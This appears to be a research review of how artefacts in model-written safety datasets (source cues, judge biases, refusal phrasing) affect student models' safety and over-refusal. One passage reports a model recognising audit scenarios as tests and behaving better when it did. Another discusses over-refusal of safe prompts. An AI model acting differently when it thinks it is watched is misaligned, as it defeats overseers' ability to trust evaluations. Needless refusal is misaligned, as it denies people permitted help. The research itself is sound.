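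The researchers measured how varied the vocabulary of the generated biographies was and how much they differed in meaning from human-written ones. The results for seeded generation depended heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At low temperatures, the biographies had a much narrower vocabulary than human ones, and the continuations stayed closer in meaning to their openings than human continuations did. At a temperature of 0.9, the vocabulary was about as varied as in the human text. Few-shot generation was similarly varied at that temperature, but its biographies were consistently further from the human ones in meaning.

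Using three changing demonstrations produced varied text but gave less control than starting from the opening of a real biography. Part of the seeded method's advantage may come from the human text it retains. With the 30-token openings the team used for training, the model wrote only about 52% of an average biography. Each opening also comes from a different real person's biography, so the set keeps much of the original mix of careers and backgrounds.

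Proskurina and colleagues then trained the model on its own biographies for five rounds, generating a new set each time. When each round started from the previous round's model, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 42.1% to 32.1% with seeded data and to 24.6% with few-shot data, which is about what guessing would give. The score for how unequally the model recognised men's and women's professions (higher is worse) rose from 13.2 to 19.4 with seeded data. With few-shot data it peaked at 18.8 then fell to 13.5, but by then the model's accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80.1% to 71.7%.

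When every round started again from the same model, few-shot data gave slightly worse results on both measures, with 37.3% against 39.1% on MMLU and 18.9 against 17.9 on inequality. Neither method was consistently better. The model was also learning from its own writing, so these results may not apply to a strong teacher and a separate student.

Few-shot generation in this study could draw on about 990 biographies per profession, enough for over 160 million different sets of three demonstrations. A safety team with ten carefully checked borderline prompts can form only 120 such sets. If all ten prompts share a topic or a sentence form, every set will share it too.

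### Asking for variety in words

Some safety datasets also vary the demonstrations. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024), Mixtral 8x7B wrote ten variations of each harmful prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse. Its prompt included two requests from other harm categories as examples of categories the new questions had to avoid. These were chosen at random each time, so no single pair affected the whole dataset. However, the harmless prompts came unchanged from Alpaca, so any difference in style between the two sources could reveal the label.

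Developers also tell teacher models not to copy the examples in their prompts. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 one existing rewrite as a reference and instructs it, in capital letters, not to replicate the rewrite's approach or scenario. The teacher therefore has to learn from the example while ignoring two of its most noticeable features.

Another option is to specify the variety directly. *The Safety Operator* sets quotas for its harmless prompts: about 150 educational or analytical pairs, at least 22 creative ones and at most four practical or protective ones. Each harmless prompt must share sensitive vocabulary with its harmful counterpart. The harmful prompts must be direct requests of 12 to 14 words. Quotas prevent one framing from dominating by accident, but these rules could create a new cue. If analytical framing is common among the harmless prompts and rare among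 the harmful ones, a student can use it to tell them apart.

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) used examples, two teachers and a list of things to avoid to produce requests that models would refuse. The requests covered five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive and against policy. The team gave both GPT-4 and Gemini examples for every category, then mixed their outputs into a set of 100 requests per category. Mixing the teachers within each category is sensible because a teacher's style is then a weak clue to the category, as long as both contribute similar shares. The paper says this approach ensures variety in phrasing, style and specificity, but presents this as a reason for the design, not a measured result.

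Sharma and colleagues gave both teachers the same instruction to leave out disclaimers, moral framing and any mention of safety rules. Real users seldom add a warning to a harmful request, so such additions would be artefacts of having a safety-trained model write it. The instruction shows which artefacts they expected, but not how often the teachers would have produced them without it.

Cui and colleagues' rules for OR-Bench are better evidence of actual habits, because the team added them after reading Mixtral's outputs. One rule forbids using words such as "however" or "but" to reverse a prompt's meaning. Mixtral had presumably been writing prompts that began with something harmful and then reversed it. Such prompts are easy to write, and a student model can easily recognise them.

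### Control and variety

A demonstration helps most when the wanted quality is hard to describe. For example, a developer may find it easier to show a borderline prompt than to define how close to the boundary a prompt must be. However, the generated prompts may also resemble the demonstration in ways that don't matter.

Whether to include an example in the prompt depends on how many valid and distinct outputs result. Suppose a zero-shot prompt produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50% are valid and 80% of the valid ones are distinct. That leaves 400 useful outputs. If a one-shot prompt raises validity to 90% but lowers distinctness to 30%, it leaves 270. With distinctness at 60%, it would leave 540. These figures are invented, but they show why validity alone is a poor measure of a prompt. Lost variety is also harder to fix later than invalid outputs. A filter can remove invalid outputs, at the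 risk of adding its own bias, but it can't supply kinds of output that the teacher never wrote.

The measured comparisons in this section come from question answering and biographies, not safety data. They show that the choice of demonstrations can affect a student model's accuracy and that changing the demonstrations can produce varied text. The safety prompts mostly show which prompting methods developers chose.

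None of these studies isolates the effect of one-shot prompting on borderline safety examples. The claim that a single demonstration makes such examples too similar is therefore a reasonable inference from how demonstrations work and from results on other kinds of text, but the size of the effect is unknown.

An experiment to measure the effect of demonstrations would keep the teacher, the instruction and the harmful starting prompts the same, and vary only the number of demonstrations (none, one or several). The one-demonstration condition would need many different examples, because the result with any single example could reflect its topic or wording. People would have to check which outputs were valid without knowing which prompt produced them. The experimenters would then train a separate student for each condition, using the same number of valid examples, and test each student on borderline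 prompts written by people.

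## What inspections of generated datasets find

Researchers can look for artefacts in a finished dataset before anyone trains a chat model on it. They compare the texts under each label, train small classifiers to search for cues, count missing examples and ask people to check the labels. The main method comes from research on language datasets that predates today's chat models.

### Clues to the label

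Natural language inference is the task of judging what one sentence implies about the truth of another. To build the SNLI dataset, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences about it. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. The label describes how the new sentence relates to the caption, so the label should be hard to predict from the new sentence alone.

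Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, hid the captions and trained a simple text classifier on only the sentences crowdworkers had written. It chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. The crowdworkers had apparently taken shortcuts. They often made a sentence false by using a word such as "nobody" or "never", and made one true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Possibly true sentences tended to be longer because workers added a purpose or a cause. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) repeats the test on SNLI with a newer model, which was most confident about false sentences and relied on much the same negation words.

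Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts. A dataset can be full of them even if every label is correct, since a false sentence containing "not" is still false. The problem is that "not" appears too often with one label, which nobody will notice by reading examples one at a time.

Some of the patterns probably came from the instructions, since people, like models, seem to copy incidental features of a demonstration. The instructions included a worked example about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly tied to true sentences.

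Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three language models follow the crowdworkers' instructions to write new sentences for a third of the captions. They then trained a stronger classifier than the 2018 one, again without the captions. It scored 72% on the human sentences, 86% on Mistral 7B's, 91% on Llama 2 70B's and 96% on GPT-4's. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's false sentences, over a fifth of them. In Mistral's data, the words "sitting" and "couch" indicate that a sentence is false, and both appear in the prompt.

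The two researchers also checked 300 labels from each dataset by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of the labels in GPT-4's dataset and 92.7% of those in the human data. A developer who checked only the labels would have picked GPT-4's dataset as the best of the four, even though its sentences reveal the label most often.

A student model won't necessarily use an artefact that a classifier can find. A classifier that never sees the caption has only artefacts to go on, but a student that sees both sentences could learn how they relate. To test whether such models use artefacts, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test pairs by whether the caption-blind classifier had labelled them correctly. The best of three models trained on whole pairs scored 93.4% on the pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. They conclude that the models relied heavily on artefacts. That would produce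 such a gap, but some of the pairs the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

### When each label has its own source

Safety datasets often take their harmful examples from one source and their harmless ones from another. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023; a different group from the one that built SAGE) needed both kinds to train a filter for harmful prompts. They took 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, which has no harmless ones, and had ChatGPT write 520 safe prompts. They simply asked it for 100 "safe and useful prompts for an LLM" and repeated the request until they had enough.

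The harmful and safe halves of the dataset have prompts of similar length, averaging about 16 and 15 tokens respectively, but the examples printed in the paper differ in topic and wording. The safe ones ask about solar energy, Halloween traditions and the life of Marie Curie, while the harmful ones ask for a fraud tutorial, a hacking program and a fake news website. All five harmful examples begin with "create", "develop" or "write", and none of the five safe ones does, so a rule based only on the first word would classify all ten correctly. Ten examples picked by the researchers are weak evidence about the other 1,030, but they show that several cues can separate the classes at once.

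Source and label vary together, which statisticians call confounding, so a student model can't tell from the data which of them it should learn. A source cue, meaning any feature that reveals who wrote a text, then works as well as the label itself. Kumar and colleagues' test set couldn't detect this problem, because its 120 prompts of each kind came from the same two sources as the 400 used for training.

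An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and a certain phrase opens 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. A student that labels a prompt safe if it opens with the phrase, and unsafe otherwise, scores 90%. Now suppose 30% of real users open with the phrase, whether their requests are safe or not. The student then labels 30% of the safe requests and 70% of the unsafe ones correctly, an average of 50%, which is no better than chance.

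In general, if the phrase opens a share $s$ of safe prompts and a share $u$ of unsafe ones, and the classes are equally large, the rule's accuracy is

$$\frac{s + (1-u)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s-u}{2}$$

A phrase is useful as a cue only if it appears in a larger share of one class than of the other. Even a fairly rare phrase can be useful if it occurs in only one class, while a phrase that is very common in both is useless, however artificial it sounds. A developer looking for source cues should therefore compare the classes with each other as well as the whole dataset with human text.

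### Telling which model wrote a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how well a classifier could tell which language model wrote a text. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on 1,000 more from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

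They then altered the answers to see where the cues were, and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy among five models |
|---|---|
| Answers with punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
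| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Much of the signal is in word choice, since shuffling the words lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about six points. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "such as", and Claude often used "according to" and "based on". But some of the signal must come from something other than word choice, because the classifier still did well after paraphrase and translation replaced most of the words. The models also differ in what they include and how much detail they give.

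A developer can't hide the origin of safety data just by running it all through a second model. The traces that remain also make authorship an easy cue to the chosen answer in preference data like SAGE's.

The classifier was much less accurate on closely related models. It scored 59.8% when distinguishing four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. When the same model wrote all the answers and only the sampling method varied, accuracy was never far above chance. So a developer who generates both classes with one model removes most of the differences that come from the choice of model, though the instructions used for each class may still introduce others.

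These results come from ordinary chat answers, and safety prompts are much shorter. The classifier's accuracy rose with the length of the text and levelled off at around 256 tokens. A 15-token prompt should carry a weaker signature, but probably not a negligible one, because the classifier reached about 50% accuracy with a single token.

### Examples the teacher would not write

Missing examples are harder to find than repeated phrases, because the finished dataset contains no trace of them. Finding them requires comparing what a developer requested with what the teacher supplied. *ToxiLab* (2024) does this with six families of open models. It uses five datasets of human-labelled text, covering hate speech, sexual content, violence, self-harm and political content aimed at public figures. In the first stage, the researchers prompted each model for new harmful examples and recorded the share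 that were valid. They report this share for two of the five categories.

| Model | Political content | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Vicuna-13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| LLaMA-13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| LLaMA-7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| Falcon-7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| Bloom-7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma-7B | at least 50% | refused |

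If a developer asked LLaMA-13B for 1,000 political examples and 1,000 examples of hate speech, at least 850 of the political examples would be valid, but at most 100 of the hate speech examples would be. Unless someone corrected the imbalance, a safety classifier trained on the valid examples would get very little hate speech in its training data. Mistral-7B would have produced a balanced set from the same requests, so the imbalance depends on the teacher model.

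The success rate counts valid examples, so failures include off-topic and harmless output as well as refusals. *ToxiLab* attributes the gaps for Gemma and Bloom to frequent refusals caused by safety training. The models are small and at least two years old, so the figures are weak evidence of which topics a current teacher would refuse.

The examples that the models did write were also narrower than real abuse. They were often repetitive or formulaic, and they tended to be blunt where the researchers wanted subtlety. This gap is within categories, so counting examples per category won't reveal it. For borderline data it may be the worse of the two gaps, because subtle abuse is what a safety classifier is most likely to miss.

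Filling such gaps from another source can again let a model predict the label from the source. This happens if a team adds human-written hate speech because its teacher refused to write any, while the teacher writes all the harmless examples.

### Wrong labels and easy examples

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the larger human checks of model-written data. A language model wrote 154 sets of test questions about other models' personalities, political views, ethics and willingness to pursue dangerous goals. For most sets, it wrote statements that a certain kind of person would agree with and others that the person would reject. For example, the test of whether ends justify means includes the statement that "it's necessary to hurt some people" for larger social goals.

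Three crowdworkers judged each example in samples from 133 of the generated datasets. By majority vote, 95.5% of the labels were correct and 94.5% were unambiguous. The workers' written comments were more mixed. Quality was lower on complex topics, variety was limited, and examples with some labels were more varied than those with others. Most examples also tested a strong version of the target behaviour.

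The filter may explain that last finding. The team generated 5,000 statements for each label and kept at most 500, choosing those whose labels a second model was most confident about. Confidence is highest for clear-cut cases, so this filter raises label accuracy partly by discarding borderline ones. That did little harm here because the team was testing for broad tendencies, but it would remove the examples needed by a team collecting borderline safety prompts.

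High average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one type of example. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 examples, 100 of them borderline, 95.5% label accuracy means 45 labels are wrong. If all 45 errors fall among the borderline examples, 45% of the labels there are wrong. A check of labels should therefore report accuracy on borderline examples separately.

### Judges that respond to an apology

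Developers increasingly leave the checking to other models. If a judge model responds to style, the preference labels it supplies will partly record style.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judge models, all from 2024 or earlier, on answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics. In one test, they asked the judge to choose the safer of two answers that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. The correct verdict was a tie, because the apology didn't change the content that followed. For instance, a set of tweets promoting a conspiracy theory still appeared in full after the apology.

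Most judges preferred the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for it was 97 on a scale where 100 means choosing it every time, and GPT-4o's was 83. Command R preferred the other copy, at −49, while the larger Command R Plus had almost no preference, at −2. Neither a judge's size nor its agreement with human raters reliably predicted whether it would prefer the apologetic copy.

The test exaggerates the practical effect, because the two answers were otherwise identical. In a second test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare answers from two different models and added the apology to one model's answers. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The order of the answers had a larger effect, of up to 29 points, though a developer can cancel that out by showing each pair in both orders. For borderline answers, the apology's effect is probably between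 those in the two tests, since such answers are often close in safety and a small cue can then decide the verdict.

Comparing the judge with human raters may not expose the problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. A judge that checked only for apologies would agree with human raters most of the time, as would one that assessed safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, raises a similar concern about layout, because refusals are often formatted differently from answers that comply.

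Newer judges generally seem more robust, but not all of them are. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that most of eight judges barely changed their verdicts when the text around an unchanged reply was different, and one guard model was practically unaffected. However, one judge reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts in the worst case.

### Judges and related models

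A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where the judge is related to the teacher. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate student on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another on two general benchmarks.

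For each pair of students, the researchers calculated a leakage score from the win rates given by the two related judges. They averaged the two judges' win rates for each student, then calculated how far the rate from the student's own teacher exceeded that average, as a percentage of the average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' results. If each teacher gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that student 38%, the score would be 24%.

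The score was 23.6% for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from an older series by the same developers. Between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was about zero.

A high score can reflect a difference in standards rather than unfair judging, because judges can differ on what makes a good answer and a teacher naturally writes answers that meet its own standard. To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning. This lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0% in a version of the GPT and Gemini comparison, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Style therefore accounts for part of the preference, and the rest may come from a real difference in standards or from something the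 rewriting missed.

The judges favoured their own students' answers but did little better than guessing when asked to identify them. A small classifier, however, told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a text is therefore a poor check for this bias.

The benchmarks covered general tasks, so the size of the effect on safety judgements is unknown. The effect was larger for subjective questions than for those with a definite answer, and whether a borderline request deserves a reply is rather subjective. The obvious risk is in pipelines that use one model throughout, as FalseReject recommends, because a model's review of its own text isn't independent.

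### Scenarios that look like tests

Developers also use models to write whole situations, such as a simulated user with an aim and a history. If these situations look artificial, a model may behave differently in them than in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Anthropic investigated it in its alignment assessments of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

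*Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model recognised it was being tested in about 29% of audit scenarios, judging by its internal activity and not by what it wrote. According to the summary, suppressing the internal patterns linked to testing and monitoring made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests thus seems to have depended on recognising them as tests.

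The 29% figure doesn't isolate the effect of model-written text, because a model might also recognise a test from an implausible plot or a convenient opportunity to misbehave, and people can write those too. Audit scenarios also aren't training data, though developers can produce both by similar methods. In training, a student model might learn to be careful only in conversations that look synthetic. Before training, a developer could measure how recognisable model-written conversations are by mixing them with real ones on the same topics and seeing how often a classifier can separate them.

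## Experiments that train chat models on a stronger model's answers

Researchers test whether artefacts in a dataset affect a chat model by training copies of one student model on answers from different sources and comparing how the copies behave. Wang and colleagues did this in *More is Less*, using preference pairs for safety training. Students were much safer after training on pairs in which they had written both answers than on pairs in which GPT-4o had written the chosen answer.

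### Seven sets of preference pairs

The experiment used six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The team first fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then took 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and built seven sets of preference pairs, each by a different method. In four of the sets, a reward model or human annotators ranked the candidate answers. In the other three, the team picked the chosen answer by its source alone, and the rejected answer always came from the student.

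After preference training, the team tested each student on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows attack success rates for one student and the average over all six, calculated from the published results.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of six students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own, ranked best | Student's own, ranked worst | 16% | 14.3% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 30% | 22.2% |
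| Dataset answer that annotators preferred | Dataset answer that annotators rejected | 27% | 25.7% |
| Best from a pool of six small models | Worst from the same pool | 26% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 56% | 53.8% |
| A larger model's | Student's own | 50% | 54.8% |
| Dataset answer that annotators preferred | Student's own | 64% | 56.5% |

A rate of 30% measured on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about nine points, so the differences between 26%, 27% and 30% could be due to chance. The gap between 16% and 56% is far too large to be chance, and self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six students. A repeat with 10,000 prompts from another safety dataset showed the same trend.

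The results table has no row for the students before preference training, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's answers made the students less safe or made them safer, but by less than self-generated pairs did.

Attacks counted as successful did not always produce anything usable. One test prompt asks for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. A Llama-2-7B student replied with a paragraph about what such a script should be able to do, without any code, and GPT-4o gave the reply the maximum rating for harm. The success rates are a better measure of a student's willingness to help than of how dangerous the help is.

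The team also used a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. By that measure the pool of 11 models did best, with an average attack success rate of 36%, against 54% for self-generated pairs. This is probably because the pool included GPT-4o and several large chat models, so students learned to refuse in those models' usual words. In the published examples, a student trained on the pool begins its refusal with "Sorry, but I can't", while one trained on its own answers calls the instruction "not appropriate for this platform". A search for stock phrases could miss the second refusal.

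Wang and colleagues describe the damage as specific to safety. When they built pairs from general prompts instead, average scores on five tests of knowledge and common sense hardly depended on which model wrote the answers. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58% with every method. However, the students and prompts differed from those in the safety experiments, and tests of this kind mostly measure knowledge acquired before preference training. Some scores on individual tests changed more than the averages. One Mistral student scored 37% on MMLU after training on GPT-4o's answers and 43% after training on its own. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 50% with GPT-4o's answers and 39% with its own.

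### Why an easy cue can end the learning

The students learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Take a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the probability that the student currently gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability under a frozen copy of the student from before training. The margin for the pair is

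$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

It grows as the chosen answer becomes more probable than it was, or the rejected answer less probable. The constant $\beta$, which Wang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the student must move from the frozen copy to gain a given margin. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

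$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

A pair's effect on the student depends on the slope of this loss, which has size $1 - \sigma(m)$. At the start, the student and the frozen copy are identical, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the slope is 0.5. At a margin of 5, the slope is about 0.007, or one seventy-fifth of its starting value, so the pair has almost stopped changing the student.

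The formula does not account for how the student reached the margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 requires the two log ratios to differ by 50. If each answer has 100 tokens, the student can reach that difference by making every token of the chosen answer about 28% more probable and every token of the rejected one about 22% less probable. A general shift from its own phrasing towards GPT-4o's could produce this margin on thousands of pairs at once. The student would then stop learning from those pairs before it had learned which requests to refuse.

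A shift in style increases the margin much less when the student wrote both answers, because it raises or lowers the probability of both by similar amounts and the two terms in the margin mostly cancel. A larger margin has to come from something that differs between the answers. If the reward model ranked them by safety, that difference is more likely to be the safety of the content.

The training curves fit this account. With GPT-4o's answers, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, while with self-generated pairs it stayed higher and fell slowly. But a fast drop shows only that the pairs were easy to tell apart. It would also occur if GPT-4o's answers were all refusals and the student's answers were all harmful, which is the difference safety training is supposed to teach.

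### Looking for the cue

Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier, which scores a text by a weighted sum of its features, to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly every chosen answer close to 1 and nearly every rejected answer close to 0. On self-generated pairs, the scores of chosen and rejected answers overlapped.

They also plotted each student's attack success rate against the classifier's loss on its training set. Students did best when the classes were moderately separable, which the team calls a "sweet spot", and badly when the classes were almost perfectly separable. Students also did less well when the classes were very hard to separate, perhaps because the chosen answers weren't consistently safer.

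The pattern is consistent with a source cue, but the most separable sets were also the ones in which nobody had compared the two answers. A set could also be highly separable because of the behaviour it is meant to teach, for example if every chosen answer refuses and every rejected one complies. A developer who filtered out separable pairs would lose these useful pairs too.

To identify the cue, the team removed three obvious candidates, one at a time, from the set that pairs annotators' preferred answers with the student's own. The attack success rate for this set was 51%.

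| Change to the training pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Chosen and rejected answers matched for average length | 49% |
| Role labels, list symbols and other formatting removed | 60% |
| Only pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes helped, and with 100 test prompts even the rise to 60% could be due to chance. The controls make it unlikely that length, formatting or relevance alone is the main cause. They don't rule out other cues to the source, because Sun and colleagues found that authorship shows in much more than these three features. Repeating the separability test after each control would have shown whether the pairs had become harder to tell apart.

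### A stronger author or only a different one

Wang and colleagues emphasise that a stronger model's answers don't necessarily make good chosen examples, but their results suggest that strength isn't the main problem. When paired with the student's own answers, the answers that annotators preferred did slightly worse on average than GPT-4o's. Annotators only selected those answers, which came from models derived from Alpaca that are much weaker than GPT-4o.

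The same chosen answers appear in another of the seven sets. The average attack success rate was 25.7% when the rejected answers also came from the original dataset, and 56.5% when they were the student's own answers. Because the chosen answers were the same in both cases, their quality can't explain the difference.

Using the student's own answers as the rejected ones meant that authorship perfectly predicted the label. It had barely predicted the label in the original pairs, because similar models had written both answers. A person had also compared the two answers in each original pair, whereas nobody had checked that the chosen answer was better than the student's.

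The missing check could do harm even if the student learns no stylistic shortcut. Suppose a student already refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts and GPT-4o refuses all of them. Both answers are refusals in 60 of the pairs, and training on those pairs makes the student's own way of refusing less probable. If GPT-4o's wording doesn't fully replace it, the student may refuse less often than before. Ranking the student's answers with a reward model would avoid some of this, because it tends to pair a safe answer with an unsafe one whenever the student has produced both.

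The four ranked sets all did much better than the three unranked ones, which fits both explanations. Telling the explanations apart would require a set in which a reward model ranks GPT-4o's answer against the student's, so that either could be chosen. Wang and colleagues list such a set among their methods, but the results table has no figures for it. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that treating another model's answer as good and the student's as bad, without comparing them, gave poor safety results in all six students.

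### Copying o1-mini's refusals

Preference training always includes a rejected answer, so the student can exploit the contrast between it and the preferred one. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected answer, but copying a safer teacher can still make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to 28,190 prompts, in ten languages, designed to draw unsafe replies. They wanted to strengthen safety in languages other than English, where it is often weaker.

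They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, again in ten languages, four of which had been in the training data. GPT-4o classified each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid (unintelligible or irrelevant). The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts. The last column of the table comes from a later experiment that kept only o1-mini's simplest refusals.

| Student | Unsafe before training | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
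|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma's decline is well established. Five training runs averaged 19.7% with little variation, and updating all of the model's weights instead of a small added set gave 19.8%. Qwen's smaller rise also persisted over five runs. Llama's change was not statistically significant, and in three of its four runs the unsafe rate ended slightly below the starting value. But the share of safe replies in those three runs also fell, from 77% to about 71%, because more replies were invalid.

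The unsafe rate also rose in larger student models, from 3.2% to 11.6% for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 4.8% to 11.6% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but only from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B.

An increase in unsafe replies can come partly from the student model becoming better able to answer in a language. Before training, 87% of Qwen3-8B's replies in Swahili were invalid and so could not count as unsafe. Training made fewer of them invalid and more of them unsafe, although the training data contained no Swahili.

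In one published example, a prompt in Korean asked whether to wear gloves when putting anthrax into a letter. The teacher refused in a few sentences, but the Llama student gave handling precautions, including advice to wear gloves, and then warned the user not to break the law.

### Answers close to the line

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the more nuanced answers were responsible. Many of o1-mini's replies discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing in a sentence or two. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, it mentioned motorways and employment but stressed that no one could separate such policies from his crimes. The Gemma student's reply to the same question kept the form of a balanced answer but lost much of the judgement, opening with the crimes and then listing ideas of his that had appealed to Germans at the time.

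To estimate how common such answers were, the team had a Gemma 3 model sort all of o1-mini's replies. It classed 57.2% as simple refusals, 33.1% as "boundary" answers and 9.7% as neither. A boundary answer was safe but close to harmful material, for example because it discussed a dangerous topic in depth. The definition was based on layout as well as content. It also covered answers with lists, bullet points or maths questions, because earlier research had linked these formats to a loss of safety.

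Training only on the simple refusals brought the Llama and Qwen students below their original unsafe rates. Gemma improved too, but its unsafe rate was still more than twice its original level. The team attributes the gains to the removal of boundary answers. That is plausible, but the smaller dataset also left out the answers classed as neither, some of which were replies in which o1-mini had complied with a harmful request. It was also 43% smaller, so the students had less training. Training on a random sample of the same size from the full set would have shown how much of the improvement came from size alone.

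The result complicates training students to handle borderline requests well, because boundary answers show how to discuss a sensitive subject without helping someone do harm. Removing them could teach a student to refuse the whole subject. The experiment's safety test could not detect this because it contained no harmless requests that look harmful. FalseReject's students, by contrast, learned from nuanced answers and mostly kept their safety scores, though those answers followed a fixed plan and the students differed from those in this experiment.

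The team proposes two further causes, which they did not test separately. One is that the student amplifies the teacher's own weaknesses. Testing this would require removing o1-mini's unsafe replies but keeping the boundary answers. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. All three students got worse at grade-school maths problems, with Llama, for example, falling from 70% to 63%. Forgetting may explain the loss in maths, but that loss did not always come with a loss in safety. After training on simple refusals, Llama scored 61% in maths, although its safety had improved.

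The experiment also used only one teacher. It did not include a student trained on its own refusals to the same prompts, or on answers to unrelated harmless questions. The results show that copying a safer model can make a student less safe, but they can't show that training on answers from a different source would have avoided the problem.

### How a refusal begins

A teacher's refusals can also affect how a student treats harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* isolates the effect of the refusals' structure by using one model, Llama-3.3-70B, to write every version. The model rewrote each of 256 sampled safety answers in several forms. One form opened with a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gave a reason. Other forms had only the statement or only the reason. The researchers mixed each version with the same 1,024 general examples and fine-tuned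 four base models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants.

The table shows how often two of the students complied with the safe prompts in XSTest, where higher is better, and with the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct, where lower is better.

| Safety answers in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B, safe prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts | Mistral-7B, safe prompts | Mistral-7B, harmful prompts |
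|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

Leaving out the refusal statement greatly reduced over-refusal. Compliance rose slightly on this set of harmful prompts, but not on AdvBench for Llama, and the researchers found no consistent loss of safety on four tests that included jailbreaks.

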